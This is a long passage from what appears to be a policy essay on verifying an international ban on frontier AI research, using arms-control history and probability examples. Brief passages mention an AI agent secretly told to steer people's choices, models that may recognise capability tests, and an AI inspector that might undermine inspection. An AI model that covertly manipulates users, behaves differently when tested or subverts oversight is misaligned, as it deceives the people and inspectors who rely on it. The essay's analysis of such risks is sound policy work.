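The draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including employees, suppliers and officials, along with their families. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for it, and confidentiality clauses in their contracts would be void. Other countries would offer them asylum and safe travel. Two American laws are precedents for this. A 1949 law allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from former Soviet states.

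Scher and colleagues would also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret state project might not produce a fine to share, so the treaty's members would have to pay into a fund for the rewards. Scher and colleagues warn that a government may see such rewards as paying its citizens to defect.

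Large projects are more likely to leak. If each of n people has a probability q of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 200 people work on a secret project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of them does is 87 percent. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but the same security service selects and watches all of them, so the real chance would be lower.

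Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, look for payments that suggest someone is renting chips or hiring researchers, and recruit sources close to people with the right skills. The draft would also let inspectors monitor where former AI researchers work. Several specialists in the same subject leaving for an employer nobody could identify would be a good reason to investigate. Even so, Scher expects AI projects to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are their only notable physical trace and research needs few of them.

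**Interviews** have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entitles inspectors to question staff at the sites they visit. Under the draft, the United States and China would question people who used to do restricted research or now work on something close to it. The researcher's own government could send an observer to make sure the interviewers behave properly, but a researcher is unlikely to admit to secret work with the observer in the room.

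Inspectors could still learn something by asking ten colleagues separately what they did last spring and comparing their answers with travel and payroll records. They should interview everyone on a routine schedule, so that being called in does not mark anyone as a suspect or an informer. If the answers conflict, inspectors could ask to search offices and computers, since most researchers record their ideas and results. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve such searches.

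### A known laboratory

Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek have the skills and chips for forbidden research, but inspectors know where these companies are, and the companies generally obey the law. The main risk is that their permitted work gradually becomes forbidden work, or that a small team uses the permitted work to hide forbidden work.

The draft would place full-time auditors from the United States and China inside selected organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor in a laboratory could read research plans, attend meetings and get to know the staff, who might then find it easier to report a concern.

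No auditor could read all the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks mostly on their own) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, of which its staff read about 50.

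Scher therefore favours automated code review. An AI system would examine all of a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents. To protect the laboratory's other secrets, it would report only findings relevant to compliance, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would need proof that the laboratory had given the system all its code and not a cleaned-up copy. They would also need to know that the AI was competent, hard to trick and not working to undermine the inspection.

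One way to test the system would be to plant a forbidden algorithm and see whether the system flags it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar test for human reviewers, who can be too trusting. They cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

The treaty could also require laboratories to register research plans in advance. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse, because a laboratory could not easily claim to have misunderstood the rules if inspectors found an unregistered project.

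**Reviewing permitted training for unknown methods** may be the most useful check, because it also works against secret projects. Suppose a covert team finds a better algorithm using a few hidden chips. The team must then either run it only on those chips or use the big clusters in declared facilities, where inspectors will see a method that is not on the approved list and can ask where it came from. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest past improvements helped much less on small clusters, which makes this check look more valuable.

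Better training data would be harder to spot than a better algorithm. A carefully chosen set of practice problems looks much like an ordinary one, and Scher notes that methods for proving which data a model was trained on are not ready for use.

### Scattered researchers

Academics and hobbyists who ignored the ban would probably progress slowly, but one might find a new approach to AI that needs little compute. Most researchers want to stay within the law, earn a living and publish, so Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with controls on funding and publication. Some researchers might publish despite the ban, and inspectors could find them by reading papers and public code. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific literature for its nuclear inspections.

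Governments should also offer AI researchers other work. A ban on AI research would leave many highly paid people without jobs, and a covert project could try to recruit them. Several countries addressed a similar risk in 1994, when they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

Some people will discover a forbidden method by accident. The draft treaty requires each country to provide a secure way to report these discoveries, which would work better if people could use it without fear of punishment. None of the 28 mechanisms would reliably catch someone who worked alone on a few chips and told nobody.

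### The weaker mechanisms

Scher left the least promising ideas out of his catalogue, but several of those he kept would provide little evidence by themselves.

| Mechanism | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Regular signed statements from employees that no forbidden research is under way | Ineffective against a highly competent cheat |
| Polygraph tests | Scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening |
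| Testing models for unexplained gains in ability | Inspectors need access to the model, which may recognise the test, and nobody can predict well how able it should be |
| Letting chips run only approved models | Copy protection for digital media, the closest precedent, has a poor record |
| Keeping existing algorithms and data secret | Many of the secrets are small and easy to pass on |
| Public orders from leaders to obey the ban | They may discourage cheating but do not show whether it is happening |

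Weak evidence that is easy to collect can still be useful if inspectors use it only to decide where to look next. A polygraph result, for example, should never be enough to accuse anyone.

### When AI does the research

Most of these methods depend on the people in a project, and AI is taking over some of their work. By its own measurements, OpenAI now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation. Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at 5.7 by November. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's new code in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and more than 90 percent by November. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development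 work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

These are the companies' own figures, and more code does not necessarily mean more progress. People still set research priorities at OpenAI, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a harder test, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each paper's authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

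So agents are replacing engineering work first. That makes a secret project harder to detect, because it could do without many of its engineers and keep a few senior people to choose the direction, presumably the ones its government trusts most. At OpenAI's November ratio, each day of human work comes with 5.7 days of agents' work, for a total of 6.7 days. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, which overstates what current agents can do, 30 people could do the work of 200. If each person again has an invented 1 percent chance of reporting the project within a year, the probability that at least one of them does would fall from 87 to 26 percent.

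If AI could do all of the research, inspectors might have no researchers to interview. Scher points out that a violator would then need only compute, so the inspectors' main task would be to find hidden chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A hidden stock of chips with a thousandth of that compute could support the equivalent of thousands.

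Automation would help inspectors in declared facilities. Scher notes that monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A laboratory could record everything its AI agents write and have software check all of it, whereas few employees would accept having every conversation recorded. But the records would cover only declared chips, and some smaller models can run on consumer hardware.

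Scher also suggests preventing companies from developing models that can do AI research, for instance by limiting code to 5 percent of the training data. It is too late to do this for 2026 models, though a treaty could stop companies from training better ones. It would also be difficult to keep a violator from getting the existing models, because company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state from stealing the weights.

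### Would anyone speak up in China or Russia?

American AI workers can talk to reporters, hire lawyers and change employers. An engineer in China or Russia who told foreign inspectors about a secret state project would risk a trial for espionage, and relatives could suffer too. Asylum would help only those who could leave the country with their families. The draft makes retaliation a violation, but other governments would struggle to prove that an engineer's arrest was retaliation.

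Americans in secret military projects would face some of the same risks. The draft would protect a US government employee who told the treaty's inspectors, some of them Chinese, about a classified programme. Congress would have to change American secrecy laws for that protection to take effect, and many members would surely object.

The draft's promise to protect whistleblowers' identities also conflicts with its requirement that the agreement's technical body give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese project could therefore go straight to the Chinese government. Drafters should explicitly exempt anything that might identify the source and allow whistleblowers to report directly to another government.

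If people in one country are less willing to report violations, a lack of reports is weaker evidence that the country is complying. If each of 200 people in a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 87 percent. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, it falls to 18 percent. A year without reports from China or Russia should therefore reassure Washington much less than a year without reports from the United States reassures Beijing. American officials would have to rely more on intelligence, searches and chip records.

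Whistleblowing could work better in China when the cheat is a company or a local official. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local officials might shelter an AI laboratory in the same way. If the central government wanted to comply with the treaty, someone who exposed that laboratory would be helping it, and would be in much less danger than someone who exposed one of its own projects. The same would probably be true in Russia.

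### How governments could abuse these powers

A government that wanted to silence a critical computer scientist could accuse her of doing restricted research, search her home and read her messages. Scher warns that governments could use such mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. The risk is greatest where courts are weak, but a treaty would give all three governments new reasons to watch their scientists. Some of the proposals are far-reaching. An earlier version of the draft would have let inspectors track researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. Scher and colleagues also raise the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

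Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their agreement, but think the current path carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument depends on superintelligence being possible and fairly near. Even if those assumptions are right, the argument justifies only the powers the ban needs.

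Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, international control and transparency. In practice, the treaty could forbid police from using what inspectors collect for any other purpose, and require a judge to approve each search. It could also give accused researchers the right to have the agreement's research office decide whether their work was restricted. These rules would make it harder for a government to invent a charge under the treaty, though it could still use other laws to jail a critic.

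Some mechanisms are much harder to abuse than others. Whistleblower channels are among the least invasive, since they give the state no new power to watch anyone. Reviewing the code of large training runs mainly affects organisations with many chips. Software that records everything researchers do on their work computers would be far easier to abuse, so governments should limit it to the few laboratories that do controlled research.

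## How much certainty to require and what inspection exposes

A country could pass every check on its chips, data centres and researchers and still have a covert project, so governments that sign a research ban have to decide how much doubt to accept. For arms treaties, the usual American standard is that verification is good enough if it would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat, according to Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2010), a report for Congress. Verification can meet this standard even if inspectors miss small violations.

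Allan Krass defended a similar standard in a 1985 book for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. He argued that inspectors who try to guarantee catching every violation end up with too much ambiguous evidence, so inspections meant to build confidence create suspicion instead.

The standard helps sort violations of a research ban by how much harm missing them would do. Missing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 80 hidden H100s would do little harm, but missing a covert frontier run could be disastrous. A new training method a secret team invents on a few chips is harder to classify, because it may matter little until somebody uses it on many chips.

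Critics think the phrase "militarily significant" gives governments an excuse to do nothing. In January 2023 the US State Department said Russia was violating New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, by refusing inspections. It added that any Russian excess over the warhead limit in 2022 was not militarily significant, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Two years later it said Russia might have exceeded the limit "by a small number" in 2024. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research institute, objected that Washington could not know the number was small when it could no longer monitor compliance. In a 2026 paper, the institute argues that American officials are reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the arms control process. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's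 *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes.

The critics are right that officials can dismiss a violation as insignificant if they set the threshold for significance only after finding it. A research ban should state that threshold in advance, as a number of hidden chips or the size of a training run.

### Detection time and breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to get from its first forbidden step to a decisive result. Detection time is how long the other parties need to discover the violation and become sure enough to act. Verification is adequate only if

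detection time + response time < breakout time.

Nobody knows how much training would give a country a decisive advantage. The table shows two possibilities: a run about the size of a 2026 frontier run and one ten times larger (an arbitrary multiple). It uses the same chip speed as the earlier chip-counting examples.

| H100-equivalents the violator can use | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Time for 10²⁸ FLOP |
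|---|---|---|
| 79,000 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025) | 44 days | 14 months |
| 2 million (roughly China's whole stock at the end of 2025) | 2 weeks | 5 months |

Real projects would take longer, because they would also have to connect the chips and recover from failed experiments. But a secret team that made training ten times more efficient could get the result in the right-hand column in the time shown in the middle column. A violator that stole a finished model, or used permitted models as researchers on hidden chips, might not need a large training run.

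The last row describes a government that expels the inspectors and takes over its declared data centres. No government could use all its chips for one run, but even half of them could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in only a month. The other parties would know about the violation immediately, so better inspections would not help them. They would need to respond faster, or have a treaty that left fewer chips in working order.

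How quickly a country can respond to cheating also depends on what it has in reserve. In 2010 the State Department argued that the bombers and missiles the United States would keep under New START allowed a timely and "very significant" response to Russian cheating. The Washington Times (2010) reported this argument along with American intelligence analysts' doubts about whether they could detect the cheating. A large arsenal could make up for weak detection, but countries that had obeyed a research ban would have no comparable reserve of secret AI progress, so they would need earlier warning.

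Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that finding a forbidden training run after the model has been trained and copied is too late to count as warning. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenges.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a country runs a covert project for a year. Satellite and power surveys have a 30 percent chance of finding it, chip records 20 percent and informants 25 percent. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the checks are independent, the chance that they all miss the project is

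0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42,

so together they catch it 58 percent of the time.

The checks will sometimes raise an alarm about a country that is obeying the treaty. Let the chance of that be 10 percent a year, and suppose that before the checks the other governments thought there was a 5 percent chance of a covert project. Then the chance that an alarm means a real project is

(0.05 × 0.58) / (0.05 × 0.58 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.029 / 0.124,

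or about 23 percent. More than three alarms in four would be false, because compliance is so much more common than cheating. A year without an alarm would lower the estimate from 5 percent to 2.4 percent.

An alarm like this justifies an inspection but not a punishment. If a second, independent set of equally good checks also raised an alarm, the probability of a violation would rise to 64 percent. The second set has to measure something that the same innocent activity wouldn't also affect. A new steelworks, for example, could explain both the heat in a satellite image and a high electricity bill.

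The 58 percent figure is too optimistic if the same precautions defeat several checks. A capable security service might put the project underground, supply it with unregistered chips and staff it with loyal people. Suppose half of all covert projects were hidden from every check, and each check caught the rest at twice its original rate. Individually, the checks would still catch 30, 20 and 25 percent of all projects, but together they would catch only 44 percent. If the two weaker checks caught only projects that the strongest check would have caught anyway, the total would be 30 percent. In that case, if false alarms stayed as common, 14 percent of alarms would come from real projects.

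The chance of catching a project before it finishes is lower still if the project takes less than a year. If the 58 percent chance of detection is spread evenly over the year, a six-month project has a 35 percent chance of being caught in time, and a 44-day project has a 10 percent chance.

### One programme missed and one imagined

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections and relied on states to report on themselves. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight.

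Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention but failed. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposal because it might expose companies' proprietary information. Biological facilities are also difficult to inspect because, as Daley notes, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

In Iraq, the United States made the opposite mistake. It invaded in 2003 largely to end programmes for weapons of mass destruction that Iraq had suspended by 1996. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace the intelligence error to Iraq's earlier concealment. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. American analysts therefore expected to find little direct evidence, and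 when they found little, they did not change their minds. Their 2002 conclusion that the programmes continued rested almost entirely on presumption.

Under the invented numbers above, a government that starts out 80 percent sure its rival has a covert project would still be 65 percent sure after a year without an alarm. If it also assumed that its rival could hide from every check, a quiet year would hardly reassure it.

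Iraq also blocked inspectors, which American officials saw as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's work, argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Saddam lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search, and the security office they wanted to question was responsible for his bodyguard as well as for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes.

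### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. Access that proves a state's compliance can also reveal its military weaknesses. They express the argument as a model in which one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. In each period, arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and the monitor detects it with probability τ. G is how much better off the cheat would be after succeeding than after punishment. S is the most that the other side can offer for compliance, and so the most it can take away. Leaving out a discount for delay, the first state will comply if

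[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from discovery. It includes λ because the other side also finds out if the arming succeeds. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With invented values of S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, a state with a 10 percent chance of cheating successfully would comply if the monitor had at least a 33 percent chance of detecting it. If the state's chance of success rose to 20 percent and nothing else changed, the monitor would need an 88 percent chance of detection. Short breakout times therefore call for much closer inspection.

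There is also a limit to how much inspection a state can safely allow. If the monitor learns too much, it may do better by attacking or outbuilding the inspected state than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if inspectors can learn enough to deter cheating without reaching that limit. According to Coe and Vaynman, if inspection did not create this danger, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting the cheating.

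Their model leaves out false alarms. They say a modest number would not change the results much, but a large number would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still be punished. This matters for AI, where many clues are ambiguous.

In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They did not limit air or land forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how little ammunition and equipment it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

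A similar worry appears in a CIA (1985) note about the Soviet Union. Its writer asked why anyone would want limits so sweeping that they needed on-site inspections when the other country was hostile and obsessed with secrecy. For AI, this reasoning would favour a limit on large data centres that satellites can see, though such a limit would become less useful as algorithms improved.

Krass preferred total bans to numerical limits because any sign of the forbidden activity is then evidence of a violation. But Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a hidden weapon matters more when nobody else has any. A total ban on AI research would likewise make some violations easier to recognise, but it would also make a secret lead more valuable.

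Other scholars think domestic politics is the main obstacle to arms control. Krass observed that people often argue about verification when their underlying disagreement is about military doctrine. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent Soviet compliance with the SALT nuclear agreements, but the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because inspections that would satisfy them are usually too dangerous to accept.

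Their own best example, the 1987 INF Treaty, supports both views. The treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles and allowed intrusive inspections. It became possible partly because American negotiators found a less revealing way to inspect, and partly because Soviet leaders changed their minds. They decided that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but would not affect the balance of power.

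### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried for years to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Americans suggested 20 inspections a year, and in August 1960 the Soviets offered three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 the Soviets withdrew the offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

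By December 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was again offering two or three inspections. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), President Kennedy asked for eight to ten. He acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might occur near a sensitive defence site, and promised to accept reasonable security measures while inspectors travelled. The two leaders also disagreed about what their negotiators had said in an informal conversation. The Soviets believed the American negotiator had offered two to four inspections, but he insisted he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

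Washington lowered its demand to seven inspections a year in February 1963. In April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reported a compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Daley uses this episode to argue that technical evidence cannot settle how much verification is enough. Each side's number of inspections reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Seismology still mattered to the dispute. The US government said the Soviets could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, while The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that better seismology had made the demand for inspections seem unwarranted. Neither number would have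 brought certainty. If, to use invented figures, one of 100 suspicious tremors in a year was a test, seven random inspections would have a 7 percent chance of finding it and three would have a 3 percent chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they could still miss a test.

Daley thinks AI will make this kind of dispute worse, because better AI analysis can detect more violations in the same data but can also extract more secrets. The inspected government also has to worry about what future AI systems might learn from data it hands over today. A government that fears espionage gives inspectors less data, which leaves the other side less certain, so it asks for more access. Opponents of the treaty on that side can point to any remaining uncertainty and demand still more inspections.

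Daley's argument concerns an agreement in which the United States and China only warn each other of large training runs. A research ban would need stronger evidence, so the problem would probably be worse. He does not measure how strong the effect is. Better tools can also help a treaty. Coe and Vaynman argue that spy satellites made some Cold War agreements possible because they let each side count missiles without sending inspectors. AI analysis of satellite images could help in the same way, but it could not show what a data centre's chips are computing.

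### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. As Daley summarises the argument, the difficulty of arms control depends on how easily inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and how closely the two are mixed. Both factors make missile silos easy to control and biotechnology hard. Data centres are large and visible, but the same chips may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day.

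The table combines Daley's examples with risks that Coe and Vaynman describe in other kinds of inspection.

| What inspectors would examine | What else they could learn |
|---|---|
| Locations and chip counts | Targets for an attack, and how much compute the country could mobilise in a crisis |
| Power, cooling and breakdowns | Which substation or pump to hit, and how reliable the chips are |
| Job records and network traffic | When a laboratory runs its experiments, and which sites do secret government work |
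| Code, training data and weights | Valuable training methods, or the model itself |
| Staff | Who might be willing to become a spy |

Model weights are probably the most valuable of these secrets. A one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, and a thief who copied it would avoid the entire cost of training. A ban would make the best existing models more valuable, because nobody could legally train better ones. The United States has the most to lose from such theft while its companies lead.

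Inspectors could learn about intelligence work without seeing any of it. If a data centre became busy an hour after every foreign missile test, they could guess that it analyses missile tests. They could also estimate how much computing power an agency has and whether that capacity is growing. Governments could keep this work out of declared data centres, but other parties would then have to accept a large stock of chips they could not check.

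An attacker choosing targets would gain more from what inspectors see inside a data centre than from its address, because foreign satellites can already find the largest centres. An inspector could learn which power line has no backup, where the network cables enter and how thick the roof is. The draft treaty's chip rule would also require states to declare clusters with as few as 17 H100s, including some at military sites that satellites would never have identified as computing centres.

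### Ways to reveal less

Managed access lets the host protect unrelated secrets during an inspection. According to Wasil and colleagues, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection, which the suspected state cannot refuse and which may start within 12 hours of notice. No government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A right to inspect therefore gives little protection if governments are too cautious to use it.

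At a data centre, the host could cover screens, keep inspectors away from storage and let them open a few server racks chosen at random. This would protect the model weights well, but it could not hide the building's location or layout. Each covered screen would also leave some doubt, and a suspicious government might take it as a sign of concealment, as American officials did when Saddam Hussein restricted access to his palaces. The rules should require the host to answer the inspectors' question another way whenever it blocks their view.

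**Jointly built instruments** can replace some direct inspection. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms, and the final treaty relied on more limited ones. One problem was that the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others.

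Forbidden AI training is harder to identify than a missile, which has a fixed size and shape, because it can use the same chips and much of the same code as permitted training. Each side would also worry that the other had hidden a microphone or a flaw in the inspection equipment. They could build many identical copies and let each side take some apart at random, though this might miss a well-hidden flaw. The work is at an early stage. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, presents a design for rival states as a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes.

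**Automated reports limited to yes or no** would reveal the least. A computer that both sides trusted would examine the records and report only whether they complied with the treaty. But an inspector who could choose each question after seeing the last answer could work out exactly how many chips an agency was using, because twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one number from about a million. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

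A bare "no" would also be hard to interpret. If, for illustration, 1,000 data centres each reported once a day and 0.1 percent of the reports were wrong, there would be 365 mistaken reports a year. Someone would have to investigate them, and each investigation would reveal more than the original answer. Yes-or-no reports seem best for routine checks, with managed access for the few cases that remain unexplained.

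Daley wants all such systems to have what he calls filterability, meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from other secrets and the inspected country can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it remains conjecture that filterability would work against a state. Filterability also would not stop intelligence agencies from combining the reports with satellite images and stolen documents.

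Governments could instead give full access to a neutral organisation that reported only whether a country was complying. Coe and Vaynman note that this would remove the problem in principle. In practice, each side would have to trust that the organisation was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it. The UN inspections in Iraq give governments good reason to fear infiltration.

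### Choosing a standard short of the worst case

An official can always imagine a cheat with more chips, better algorithms and more loyal staff. In the test ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley notes that the method was real, but that opponents assumed ideal conditions for the cheat. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. He suggests that both governments agree in advance on which methods of cheating to test, disclose who pays for the tests and have independent teams repeat them. The results should include ranges of uncertainty, but details that would help a cheat should be kept secret.

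In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon, who both work on nuclear policy, also argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They recognise that governments find it harder to dismiss the worst case as the stakes rise, and that American planners never really stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But they think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

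They also warn that people who draw on nuclear history often confuse two activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear programmes inside a country are not diverting significant quantities of material to weapons. Arms control inspectors check whether rival states are keeping an agreement with each other. A research ban would need both, because a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge, or the government itself might cheat.

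The nuclear comparison also fails in more basic ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency can look for a known quantity of a physical material, but nobody knows what quantity of compute or research would be decisive. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Inspectors would therefore have to look at far more civilian activity than nuclear inspectors do. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements relied on each side being able to destroy the other even after falling slightly behind. If a small lead in AI could become a permanent monopoly, a country would have less reason to accept restraint or uncertainty.

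That makes a worst-case standard more understandable, but no easier to meet. Suppose the three governments insisted on an 80 percent chance of detecting a covert project within three months. If the chance of detection were the same in every three-month period, the checks would need to catch 99.8 percent of projects within a year, compared with 58 percent in the earlier example. Inspectors could hardly reach that rate without seeing almost everything.

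The parties could meet the same 80 percent standard if a covert project needed two years, because checks that catch 58 percent of projects in one year would catch 82 percent in two. They could lengthen this breakout time by reducing the number of chips that a violator could hide or seize. Counting and removing chips exposes fewer secrets than reading code or searching laboratories, so the parties should do that before demanding more intrusive inspections.

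## What armed forces would give up and what they would keep

Armed forces and intelligence agencies own some of the chips that a treaty would count, and want better models for their work. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not exempt them. Its training limits apply to governments as well as companies, though inspectors could use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites. A defence ministry would want to know which of its systems need better models and which would work just as well if models stayed at the level of late 2026.

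### Six military uses

Armed forces publish little about this, so the order in the table is a rough judgement.

| Use | Dependence on better general models | What a freeze would leave in service |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | High | Models that already find and exploit unknown flaws in software |
| Planning and command support | Fairly high | Tools that compare options and recommend targets |
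| Intelligence analysis | Medium | Translation, summaries and searches of images and intercepts |
| Autonomous weapons | Fairly low | Drones that navigate, recognise targets and move in swarms |
| Submarine detection | Low | Sonar and other sensors, with software trained for them |
| Missile defence | Low | Existing radars, interceptors and fire-control software |

**Cyber operations** would lose the most. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). Less capable models were already useful to attackers. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign that targeted about thirty organizations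 and breached roughly four. Under a freeze, cyber units would keep all these tools but forgo the flaws that a stronger model might find.

If models stopped improving, cyber defenders would have time to fix the flaws that existing models can find, without a stronger model exposing more. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Scher and colleagues worry that attackers will have an advantage until defenders can harden their systems.

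**Planning and command support** also benefits from better general reasoning. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists decision support, targeting recommendations and command and control among the military uses of AI, with recent examples from Ukraine and the Middle East. These tools could keep improving under a freeze. New prompting methods would stay legal, and according to Scher and colleagues, they could make an old model much better at some tasks. Staff officers could also learn when to distrust existing models and connect them to more data.

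**Intelligence analysis** depends heavily on what an agency can collect. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, years before today's language models. Agencies would still want to adapt existing models to secret material, and the draft would let them do so without telling anyone in runs of up to 10²² FLOP. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a run of that size could train a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 billion tokens, or very roughly 12 billion words. For a larger run, the treaty's inspectors would have access to the training data. No agency would willingly show a rival its intercepts, so 10²² FLOP would probably be the practical limit for training on secret data.

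**Autonomous weapons** mostly need good sensors, cheap airframes and small models that fit on board. Anthropic reports that China's military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles, and that its strategists see "intelligentization" as a way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American military. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not limit the models' capabilities. The draft treaty would do little to stop this work. It permits research on robots for specific tasks and suggests self-driving vehicles as a possible exception to the training limits. Much of the software for a self-driving lorry would also work in a self-driving tank.

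**Submarine detection and missile defence** rely on sensors, interceptors and specialised software. A freeze would barely affect the systems in service, but it would rule out the breakthroughs that some people expect from superintelligence. It would not protect submarines from narrower advances. The draft allows application-specific research, so a navy could legally train a model on ocean recordings. If that model made submarines much easier to find, it could weaken nuclear deterrence without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. Governments worried about this would need a separate agreement on anti-submarine warfare.

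### Three ways to treat military work

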